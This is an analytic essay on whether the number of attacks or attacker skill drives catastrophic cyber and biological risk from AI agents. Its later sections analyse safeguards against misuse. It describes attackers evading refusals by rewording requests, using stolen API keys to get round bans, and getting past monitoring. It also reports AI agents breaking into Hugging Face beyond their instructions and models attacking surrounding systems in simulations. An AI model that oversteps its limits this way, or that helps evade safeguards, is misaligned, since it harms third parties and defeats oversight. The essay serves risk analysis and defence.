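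The effect of volume also depends on the starting exponent. At 1.5, most of the total comes from ordinary losses. At the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette measured, a few giant losses dominate the total, and a larger number of incidents is more likely to include one far larger than the rest. They calculate that cumulative losses grow roughly as the number of incidents to the power 1/0.7, so ten times the incidents would typically produce about 27 times the total loss. With a tail that heavy, increases in volume are more dangerous than the table suggests.

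### Do better attackers make the tail heavier?

The example assumes that more capable attackers lower the exponent, but the older data give some reason to doubt this. The number of incidents in Maillart and Sornette's data grew explosively from 2000 to July 2006 and then levelled off. The proportion of large incidents to small ones stayed about the same through both periods, even though internet crime was becoming more professional.

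Their explanation is that loss sizes reflect the sizes of the victims. Most organisations are small and a few are enormous. The largest losses grew with the number of employees to the power 1.3, so an organisation with ten times the staff could lose about 20 times as many records. Once attackers were inside, taking many records seems to have been little harder than taking a few. If so, the damage depends mainly on what the victim holds rather than on what the attacker can do after getting in.

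But capability can determine which victims an attacker reaches. By the same relationship, an attacker who moves from firms with 100 employees to firms with 10,000 could steal about 400 times as many records in the worst case. An agent that enabled criminals to break into the largest organisations would make large losses more common, even if it didn't help them once they were inside.

The figures also cover only a narrow kind of harm. In the data that Edwards and colleagues used, accidents such as lost laptops were nearly twice as common as deliberate theft, which means much of the pattern has nothing to do with attackers. Sabotage may follow a different pattern, because making a factory's machines destroy themselves is much harder than shutting the factory down safely.

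A record loss is weak evidence that extreme losses have become more likely. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over the decade, and that chance variation in a heavy-tailed distribution could explain the increase suggested by headlines. The absence of large losses is also weak evidence, because attackers in the example who cause a $10 billion loss every 16 years on average still have a 53% chance of going ten years without one.

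### Can weak attackers cause a catastrophe at all?

A power law may not describe weak attackers, because it gives every attack some chance, however tiny, of causing an enormous loss. Someone who can only trick a small firm into paying a false invoice can't take more than the firm has in the bank. If such attacks can never cost more than $1 million each, ten thousand more of these attackers would add many losses but none above $1 million.

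Dividing attacks into two groups makes the point clearer:

**catastrophes per year = weak attacks × their chance of catastrophe + strong attacks × their chance of catastrophe**

Suppose that each year there are a million weak attacks that have no chance of causing a catastrophe, and 100 strong attacks that each have a one in 10,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year, or one a century. Launching ten times as many weak attacks would not change that number, but launching twice as many strong attacks would double it.

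If a weak attack has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a million of them a year would add only 0.001 expected catastrophes, but ten million would add 0.01, as many as all the strong attacks together. The argument for a cap therefore depends on whether the probability is exactly zero or just very small, and no experiment or incident count could distinguish zero from one in a billion.

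Physical safeguards can enforce the cap. If a tank's valve opens by itself when the pressure gets too high, no command sent over the network can burst the tank. A victim's limited assets can also enforce the cap, as with the false invoice. Attackers' lack of skill is a less dependable limit, since agents can supply skill.

The cap on a single victim's loss also doesn't limit the total damage when an attack spreads through connections between organisations. For example, a ShinyHunters affiliate reached the data of about 200 customers through one software provider. A small supplier may have few assets of its own but hold passwords to a hospital or an electricity company. A program that spreads by itself can turn one modest break-in into hundreds of thousands.

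### How large numbers could lead to disaster

One argument for worrying most about volume is that attacks can cause catastrophic harm by accident. Attackers don't always know what they have broken into, and an agent given a one-line goal may have even less information about what the system controls. An extortionist trying to lock an office's files could shut down equipment that keeps patients alive. If one break-in in a million has such an outcome, ten times as many break-ins make it ten times as likely, even if the attackers are no more skilled and don't want to kill anyone.

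A surge in ordinary attacks can also make serious ones worse by leaving fewer responders available. During the surge of October 2026, some response firms turned victims away. Suppose help is unavailable 5% of the time in a normal year and 50% of the time during a surge, and that a certain kind of attack becomes disastrous only if no help arrives. The surge then makes each such attack ten times as likely to end in disaster, even if the attackers are no more skilled than before.

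Maillart and Sornette's data show no such effect, since the share of large incidents stayed the same while the number of incidents rose sharply. But records have usually been stolen by the time anyone calls for help, so a prompt response should matter more in attacks that spread or keep essential services down.

Shared software is probably the strongest reason for concern about volume. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of a breach that costs $1 million, and the breaches are independent, about 100 happen each year and the total stays close to $100 million. But if all the companies use the same program, there might instead be a 2% chance each year that an attacker exploits a flaw in it to breach half of them at once. The average is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a $5 billion event about once every 50 years.

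Agents increase this danger because one attacker can use them against thousands of targets before the owners install a fix. But somebody first has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it reliably on many different systems. A single capable attacker, or a researcher who publishes such code, could be enough. The many break-ins that follow still depend on that rare skill, because the other attackers are copying the code.

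### What the gravest attacks require

The argument that capability matters more starts with attacks that do great harm to a chosen target. In December 2015, skilled attackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. To cause a blackout lasting weeks, attackers would have to do damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair or bypass, which requires understanding the particular equipment and its safety systems.

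Much of this knowledge isn't public, and attackers have few safe ways to acquire it by trial and error. They can practise on their own copy of a popular program, but few people can build a copy of a regional power grid, and experimenting on the real one may alert its operators. Having more attackers therefore doesn't make up for not knowing how the grid works.

Agents could make this kind of expertise less scarce. Russian spies have already used them to sort stolen files. An agent that reads a utility's manuals, maintenance records and emails might work out in a day what used to take a specialist months. But it would still be planning an attack on equipment it had never tested, and one wrong assumption could make the attack fail. This should be a bigger obstacle to sabotaging physical equipment than to stealing money or data.

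### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two major worms of 2017 support parts of both arguments. Both used exploits leaked from America's National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry, which spread in May, locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

WannaCry was one attack, so the number of attacks that year does little to explain the damage. It spread widely because a great many computers shared a flaw and their owners hadn't installed the fix Microsoft had released two months earlier. The attackers borrowed the most difficult part, an exploit for that flaw that only an elite team had been able to create. With that exploit, the worm did its damage even though the rest of the program was poor. It brought in little money for the damage it did, and the researcher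 Marcus Hutchins stopped much of its spread by registering a web address he had found in its code.

NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence put it into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there through company networks around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Hijacking the update took preparation and skill, which supports the argument for capability. But much of the damage fell on companies outside Ukraine that had offices or partners there, and depended on how their networks were connected.

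A worldwide disaster may require an extraordinary exploit, but the attacker who releases it can be someone without the skill to invent it. Measuring the skill of individual attackers or counting attacks would have missed this danger in early 2017. The number of people who held a reliable exploit for a widespread flaw would have been a better warning sign.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, are the closest thing to a test of what a large number of attacks can do by itself. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the following 45 minutes and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had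 not seen one succeed, though many people had expected attackers to break into unprotected servers everywhere within hours of the release.

Five days after the announcement, attempts were still increasing. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's decoy systems had received more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys of his own, which he had deliberately set up to be easy to exploit. On ordinary servers, differences in configuration made a general attack unreliable. (The millions of attempts don't represent millions of attackers, since one machine can send thousands of requests.)

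A more careful attacker did much better. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese actor. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it by country and software version to 240, and adapted an exploit to that product. The exploit alone didn't give full control, so the attacker combined it with a flaw in Linux. Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, a tenth of the 240. On 22 of them, the attacker only left a way to return later. The other two belonged to an environment linked to the US government, and there the attacker continued towards the internal network.

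The attacker had Claude Code installed and used Chinese AI models, though it is unclear how much of the work these tools did. In the same week, a huge number of crude attempts achieved almost nothing, while a small number of well-prepared ones opened a route into a government-affiliated network. This supports the view that capability matters more, but the campaign had few known victims and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

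The outcome might have been very different if a working exploit had become public. The security company Trail of Bits had one that its chief executive described as effective against standard configurations, but it chose not to release it. Nearly 30 million servers still lacked the fixes two weeks after they came out, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). If a leaked exploit had worked on only 1% of those, attackers could have taken over about 300,000 servers, more than the usual estimate of computers infected by WannaCry. The exploit would have given the crude attackers the capability they lacked, and their numbers would then have mattered a great deal.

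Defenders also changed the result. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and many organisations hurried to install the fixes. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster can't settle that, because a successful emergency response and a false alarm would look much the same afterwards. The officials' explanation that the flaws were hard to exploit is better evidence, since it also accounts for the failed attempts on unpatched servers.

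### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. It would take 126,000 break-ins costing $50,000 each to match that amount. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

The attackers had prepared for five months. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a programming tool they had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned what jobs he and his colleagues did. In September, they staged several rounds of job interviews for a second engineer, including a video call with the head of a fake company, and sent him a malicious coding test. On 20 October, they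 used his computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. They waited another nine days before using stolen credentials to start moving the money.

This required patience and detailed knowledge of one company, which fits the argument for capability. The techniques were less remarkable. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) notes that experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. The loss was so large because a few engineers' computers gave access to billions of dollars, and the thieves had worked out whose computers those were.

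Persistence may have mattered as well. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats that year. If the theft was the 58th attempt and every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about one in 58, and a group that could make only ten attempts would probably have failed. But the threats surely varied in difficulty, and they may not have been separate attempts by the same group. The June break-in also suggests that attempts weren't independent, because information from a failed attempt helped the next one succeed.

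*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it. If the agencies are right, the thieves belonged to an experienced state operation, so the theft is weak evidence about what agents add to a beginner's abilities. The published accounts mention an AI tool that belonged to the victim but do not establish whether the attackers had agents of their own.

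It is also debatable whether the theft was a catastrophe. The loss was far larger than in ordinary incidents, but Binance promised to repay its customers, nobody is known to have died, and no country lost an essential service. Thieves have good reason to keep the financial system working, since they want to spend what they steal.

### Where destructive intent meets new ability

The thieves' interest in a working financial system points to a third view. On this view, neither the number of attacks nor the skill of the best attackers matters most, because a deliberate catastrophe requires someone who both wants to cause it and can. The leading states have the ability but usually hold back because they fear retaliation or would rather spy on a power grid than destroy it. Most criminals want victims who can pay. Some people would welcome mass destruction, but so far they have generally lacked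 the means.

Suppose 20 organisations can cause national disruption, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing to do so in a given year. Together they would make one attempt every 50 years on average. Now suppose agents give 500 smaller groups the same ability, and one in 100 of these groups makes an attempt each year. The total rises to about five attempts a year, or 250 times as many. The most powerful attackers are no stronger than before, and 500 groups are too few to show up in statistics that count millions of attacks.

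On this view, the risk of catastrophe depends on how many actors are able to cause one, weighted by how willing each is to do so. More attacks by actors who lack that ability add nothing to the risk. Making the most capable state more capable adds little while it remains unwilling, although it would make an attack worse if the state changed its mind. Making the least skilled attackers more capable adds very little unless it enables many of them to cause a catastrophe, in which case it adds a great deal.

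The history of the NSA's exploits fits this argument well. The agency had the exploit behind WannaCry for years without a worldwide worm appearing, and both worms came soon after the leak. The leak gave the exploits to many more people, some of them less restrained than the NSA, without making the exploits more powerful. Two worms are a small sample, and both seem to have come from states rather than from new groups that wanted chaos. Still, they show that a capability one owner held fairly safely can cause disaster once many people have it.

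Agents may also shorten the time between wanting to do harm and being able to. Becoming an expert hacker used to take years, during which an angry person might calm down, find a job or absorb the professional norms that Schneier describes. If that person can rent or download the ability in an afternoon, they may attack before their anger passes.

There is little sign so far of groups that want destruction for its own sake. In the documented campaigns that used agents, spies wanted information, criminals wanted money and the French-speaking activist wanted to expose political opponents. But this is weak reassurance, because people who want destruction but lack the ability to attack wouldn't appear in records of attacks until that ability had spread.

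The estimate of how many groups could cross the threshold may also be too high. Agents don't give a small group an intelligence agency's access or legal protection. If destroying a particular target requires those, even excellent agents may not enable any of 500 groups to do it.

Intent isn't always necessary, either. NotPetya's damage spread well beyond the country it was aimed at, and an extortionist can shut down a hospital by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human attacker directing them. The intent-and-ability argument covers deliberate catastrophes but not accidents. How often accidents happen depends more directly on the number of attacks and how much damage each could do if it got out of control.

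### Biological weapons

The difference between raising the floor and raising the ceiling is also central to the debate about AI and biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models could raise the floor by helping people without training do laboratory work, which makes misuse easier. Specialised design tools could raise the ceiling by helping to create biological agents more harmful than existing ones. He warned that the combination could make the most harmful biological agents widely accessible.

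The two kinds of tool have since converged. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, covers language models, design tools, agents and AI-run laboratories. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most are for legitimate research, and the count doesn't measure how many people could use them to do harm.

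Helping novices do what experts can already do is more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity. A novice who learns to carry out a common break-in adds one more common break-in. But if a disease that spreads between people is dangerous enough, one successful release could be a catastrophe, so a novice may be able to cause one just by repeating the most dangerous work experts have already done.

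A computer worm is the closest equivalent in hacking to a contagious pathogen, since it also spreads without further effort from its maker. But defenders can distribute a software fix worldwide within hours, disconnect machines and restore files from backups. Vaccines take months even when everything goes well, and deaths can't be reversed. A cyberattack could still kill many people, but usually only by disrupting something else, such as a hospital or water supply, which gives defenders more chances to stop it.

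In other respects, biology is harder for attackers. A hacker can test an exploit on his own computer thousands of times at almost no cost. Laboratory work takes materials and time, and it is much harder to tell whether the result would work outside the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass deaths and had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s failed. A group can intend mass harm for years without being able to cause it, so even a modest number of newly capable attackers could matter more in biology than a large increase in attempts by people who still lack the skill.

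## What does each answer imply for safeguards against misuse?

To keep attackers from misusing their models, AI developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, run separate software that blocks some of what the models would allow, ban abusive accounts, and offer their strongest hacking tools only to people they have vetted. All of these safeguards sometimes fail. One that fails one time in ten is still very useful against thousands of opportunists, but it may do little against a spy who keeps trying.

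### Casual and determined attackers

Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts to get a model's help with an attack. If 10,000 people each try once and give up when refused, 1,000 get through. Casual misuse falls by 90%, or by less if some of the people who were refused turn to another model.

A determined attacker rewords the request and tries again. If he makes 30 independent attempts, his chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The table shows how much a better barrier would help:

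| Attempts blocked | Casual users who get through, out of 10,000 | One attacker's chance with 30 attempts | With 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3% | 26% |

If a barrier is improved so that a tenth the share of attempts get through, casual misuse also falls to a tenth, but a determined attacker can cancel the improvement by trying ten times as often. If a single success could lead to a disaster, the number of determined groups matters too. With 20 groups making 30 attempts each, even a barrier that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 45% chance of letting at least one group through, though that group would still have to carry out the attack.

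OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often two models refused cyber requests designed to get around their safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. That cuts the chance of success nearly fivefold for someone who tries once, but someone who made 30 independent attempts against GPT-6 Astra would still get through at least once about 93% of the time.

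Real attackers' chances could be quite different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed test prompts were meant to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse than they are in normal use. It also says that the tests leave out the blocking software that protects the public version. OpenAI also runs a test closer to a determined attacker's situation, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attacks.

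### Watching and banning accounts

The calculation for 30 attempts assumes that nothing happens to the attacker after a refusal. But SC Media reports that OpenAI considers repeat behaviour when deciding how to respond to misuse. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and monitors activity across conversations. The thirtieth attempt may therefore be much harder than the first.

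Bans can make a large difference. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through and each blocked attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with one account has only about a 36% chance of ever getting through, even if he keeps trying until he is banned. With five accounts, his chance rises to 89%, so the number of accounts he can get matters more than his willingness to keep trying.

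One successful attempt can also make others more likely to succeed, because the same wording may work again and whoever finds it can share it. One determined person's discovery could then help thousands of casual users get past the safeguards, at least until the developer blocks it. OpenAI therefore retests its models against methods that worked in the past.

A developer has more chances to notice an attack carried out by an agent than a single question to a chatbot. If monitoring had an independent 2% chance of recognising each step of a 200-step attack, only about 2% of such attacks would escape notice. But the steps aren't independent, because an attack that looks like ordinary security testing at one step probably looks like it at the next. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is developing ways to detect how an agent links many steps together, as well as judging each request.

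A ban must also come early enough to prevent the harm. A developer that bans a thief after his tenth victim may still protect the next thousand, but a ban can't prevent a regional blackout that a saboteur has already caused. Agents have helped criminals take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so monitoring that reacts within a day could greatly reduce total harm and still be too late to stop the most damaging attack.

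### What OpenAI's thresholds assume

Many developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies contain them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A threshold's wording indicates what kind of harm the developer expects.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI names a greater volume of existing attacks as the main danger.

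The higher threshold, Critical, concerns new abilities. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe. It requires strong safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well.

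OpenAI's thresholds for biology divide the danger differently:

| Concern | Biological threats | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Help to novices | High, if the model helps them create known threats | No separate threshold |
| More of the existing attacks | Part of the danger behind the High threshold | High |
| New abilities for experts | Critical, if the model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat | No separate threshold |
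| New abilities without human help | Critical, if the model can carry out the whole process itself | Critical |

This difference fits the greater danger that novices pose in biology, but the cyber thresholds still cover novices indirectly. A model that can complete an attack on its own can do so for a novice, so a model that reached the Critical threshold would make both novices and the most skilled attackers more capable.

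The Critical threshold requires a model to work without human intervention or from only a general goal. A model that helps an elite team break into a system nobody could have attacked before, but needs the team's constant guidance, might therefore count as High at most. The danger from that team could be as great as the danger from a Critical model, though far fewer people could use the model that way.

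OpenAI's thresholds also address only severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would take four million attacks, each causing $50,000 in damage, to reach $200 billion. The Binance theft and the NotPetya worm both did far less damage than that. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover lesser harms too, so the framework describes only the worst of the harms it tries to prevent.

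OpenAI released its first model with High safeguards for cybersecurity in February 2026. By September, it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. In tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, decided that its new safeguards were sufficient, and released the model on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was revising its safety framework in August.

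Astra was released to the public even though it had reached the Critical threshold. If OpenAI's assessment of the model is right, its safeguards now have to stop determined attackers as well as reduce the number of casual ones.

### Measures that reduce the number of attacks

Safeguards that a persistent attacker can beat may still make crime less profitable. The hacker who attacked online shops in autumn 2026 paid about $50 in model fees per breach. If refusals and bans had raised that to $500, he would have lost money on every breach that earned him less than $500. The same increase would hardly matter to a gang hoping for a $15 million ransom.

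Usage limits work in much the same way. That hacker's agents worked for an estimated 27,600 hours in three weeks, the equivalent of about 55 agents running day and night. If each account could run only five agents at once, he would have needed 11 accounts. But a limit that allows a programmer a day's work also allows a serious attack on one target. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to break into the simulated company in AISI's Zero Energy test.

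Blocking individual requests works against both kinds of attacker, but it also affects defenders, who ask many of the same questions. If 1% of a million security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest, it stops 9,000 malicious requests and 19,800 legitimate ones, so more than two-thirds of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A stricter filter would make this worse unless it was also more accurate.

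Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI expected its limits to prevent some legitimate defensive work. Anthropic tries to block less of this work by distinguishing between kinds of request. According to Guru and colleagues, safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models immediately block clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic has a verification programme for security professionals whose work involves requests that could serve either attack or defence.

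### Restricting the strongest abilities

Vetting matters most for abilities that few attackers already have. An attacker can reword a refused request in seconds, but inventing a credible employer and work history takes much longer. OpenAI's tiered vetting programme gives trusted defenders more capable and more permissive models. When OpenAI launched Astra, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later.

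OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber more tightly. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) describes a model specially trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. Only authorised security researchers can use it, according to *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic likewise studies the hacking abilities of its strongest model before the public gets access, to design safeguards first.

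The more organisations a developer vets, the more likely it is that an attacker will take over one of their accounts. If each vetted organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 10% with 100 organisations and about 86% with 2,000. An attacker with a stolen login might have only a few hours with the model before someone noticed, but that can be long enough to do harm.

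Keeping the group small also leaves some defenders without access. O’Shei (2026) argues in the blog post *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access favours companies with security budgets and leaves out the independent maintainers of the free software those companies rely on. A flaw in one small free program can expose thousands of firms, so giving its maintainer access might prevent more harm than giving it to another large bank. But the maintainer may find it harder to pass a check designed for companies.

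Vetting users also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In a later simulation based on that incident, with safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Developers need to train agents not to do this, and monitor them for it, even if every user is honest. OpenAI argues that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting access is enough on its own, because cybersecurity is relevant to almost every field.

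### Fixing flaws faster

Fixing software flaws helps against both kinds of attacker. If a firm installs a fix after three days instead of 30, attackers have 90% less time to exploit that flaw once the fix is out. A good fix also works as well against repeated attempts as against the first, so persistence no longer helps attackers exploit that flaw, though they may look for another.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders could have an advantage because AI helps them find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities. This is the best argument for restricting a model temporarily, because a few months' delay is much more useful if software makers spend it searching their own products for flaws.

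According to O'Shei, an automated system from OpenAI found and patched hundreds of flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, but each user still has to install the fixes, and many were slow to do so after the PHP flaws of October 2026. Published fixes can also show attackers where the flaws were, so organisations that update slowly may be in more danger after a fix is published. Patching doesn't help much against stolen passwords either.

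### Stolen and resold access

Bans are much less effective if attackers can easily get more accounts. Anthropic describes a criminal market for keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. Thieves collect keys that customers have accidentally left in apps and public code, or steal them with malicious software. Brokers pass them to fraudulent resellers, who replace each key when its allowance runs out.

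A criminal can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or use it to make his activity look like the owner's. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. In both cases, banning accounts the attackers had opened themselves would have achieved little.

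The trade is also risky for its customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave buyers a different model. It also used its software to steal buyers' login details, which it sold to other resellers. Criminals who can't trust their suppliers may waste time and money, but this hardly makes up for the harm to honest customers.

Stolen access lets attackers get round bans and usage limits and hides who is responsible, but it doesn't remove a model's refusals, because the same rules apply whoever pays. A key stolen from an ordinary customer also doesn't unlock tools that only vetted defenders can use. For restricted models, the danger is that someone steals a vetted defender's access. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach such models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The one attempt it describes in detail failed.

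Developers can respond by watching for changes in how each customer's key is used. If a key that a shop has used only to answer customer questions is suddenly used to scan government networks, the developer can suspend it without knowing who stole it. Misuse of a security company's key would be harder to spot, since scanning networks is part of the company's normal work.

### Open-weight models

Attackers who use an open-weight model don't need an account, so no developer can ban them, and they can try to remove the model's refusals. If a safeguard stops 90% of attackers, but 60% of those it stops switch to an open model that suits them equally well, it reduces total misuse by only 36%.

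Models that anyone can download weaken safeguards against high-volume attacks more than safeguards against new capabilities. An attacker trying old flaws and stolen passwords on a thousand websites doesn't need the best model. The suspected spies who used the program Cairn broke into ten organisations with downloadable Chinese models. Strict rules on the best closed models therefore can't prevent most ordinary attacks, though they may make such attacks less convenient.

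The gap between models still matters for the hardest attacks. Open-weight models had a seven-month lag on AISI's range The Last Ones. If the same lag applied to the abilities Astra had when OpenAI released it in September 2026, open models with similar abilities would arrive around April 2027. The real lag could be shorter or longer, because one test can't show how fast every hacking ability spreads. Restricting a model therefore delays the spread of its abilities but probably doesn't prevent it.

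OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The effect on overall risk is hard to judge because a closed model may be easier to use than an open one of equal ability, and each additional unguarded model gives attackers another choice.

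Open models also help defenders. A volunteer who maintains free software can download one without passing a company's identity check, and a hospital can use one without sending private data to an outside firm. If only vetted companies had good tools, many of the organisations most exposed to cheap attacks would go without them. Defenders who have downloaded an open model can also keep using it if its developer changes the rules.

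How much open models' help to defenders offsets their help to attackers depends on who uses them. Software makers may gain a great deal, because they can search their own code and send the fixes to millions of customers. A dental practice with no security staff is unlikely to run a hacking agent against its own network, even a free one, while a criminal has a strong incentive to run it against a thousand such practices. Open models should therefore help defenders most where someone can fix a flaw for many others at once.

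### No known cyber misuse of Anthropic's strongest models

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The company says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce how much harmful cyber work the model can do.

Working safeguards would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Attackers may have had too little access to the strongest models, or may have found that cheaper ones were good enough. The most careful attackers may also have escaped notice. If five groups misused a model and Anthropic had a 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all five only 3% of the time, but with a 10% chance it would miss all five 59% of the time.

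The finding is better evidence against widespread misuse than against misuse by a few skilled intruders. Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed some of the attackers if there had been hundreds of careless criminals, but it might have missed one disciplined espionage team. If weak attackers can't cause a catastrophe however many of them there are, then monitoring is most likely to miss the attackers who are the greater worry.
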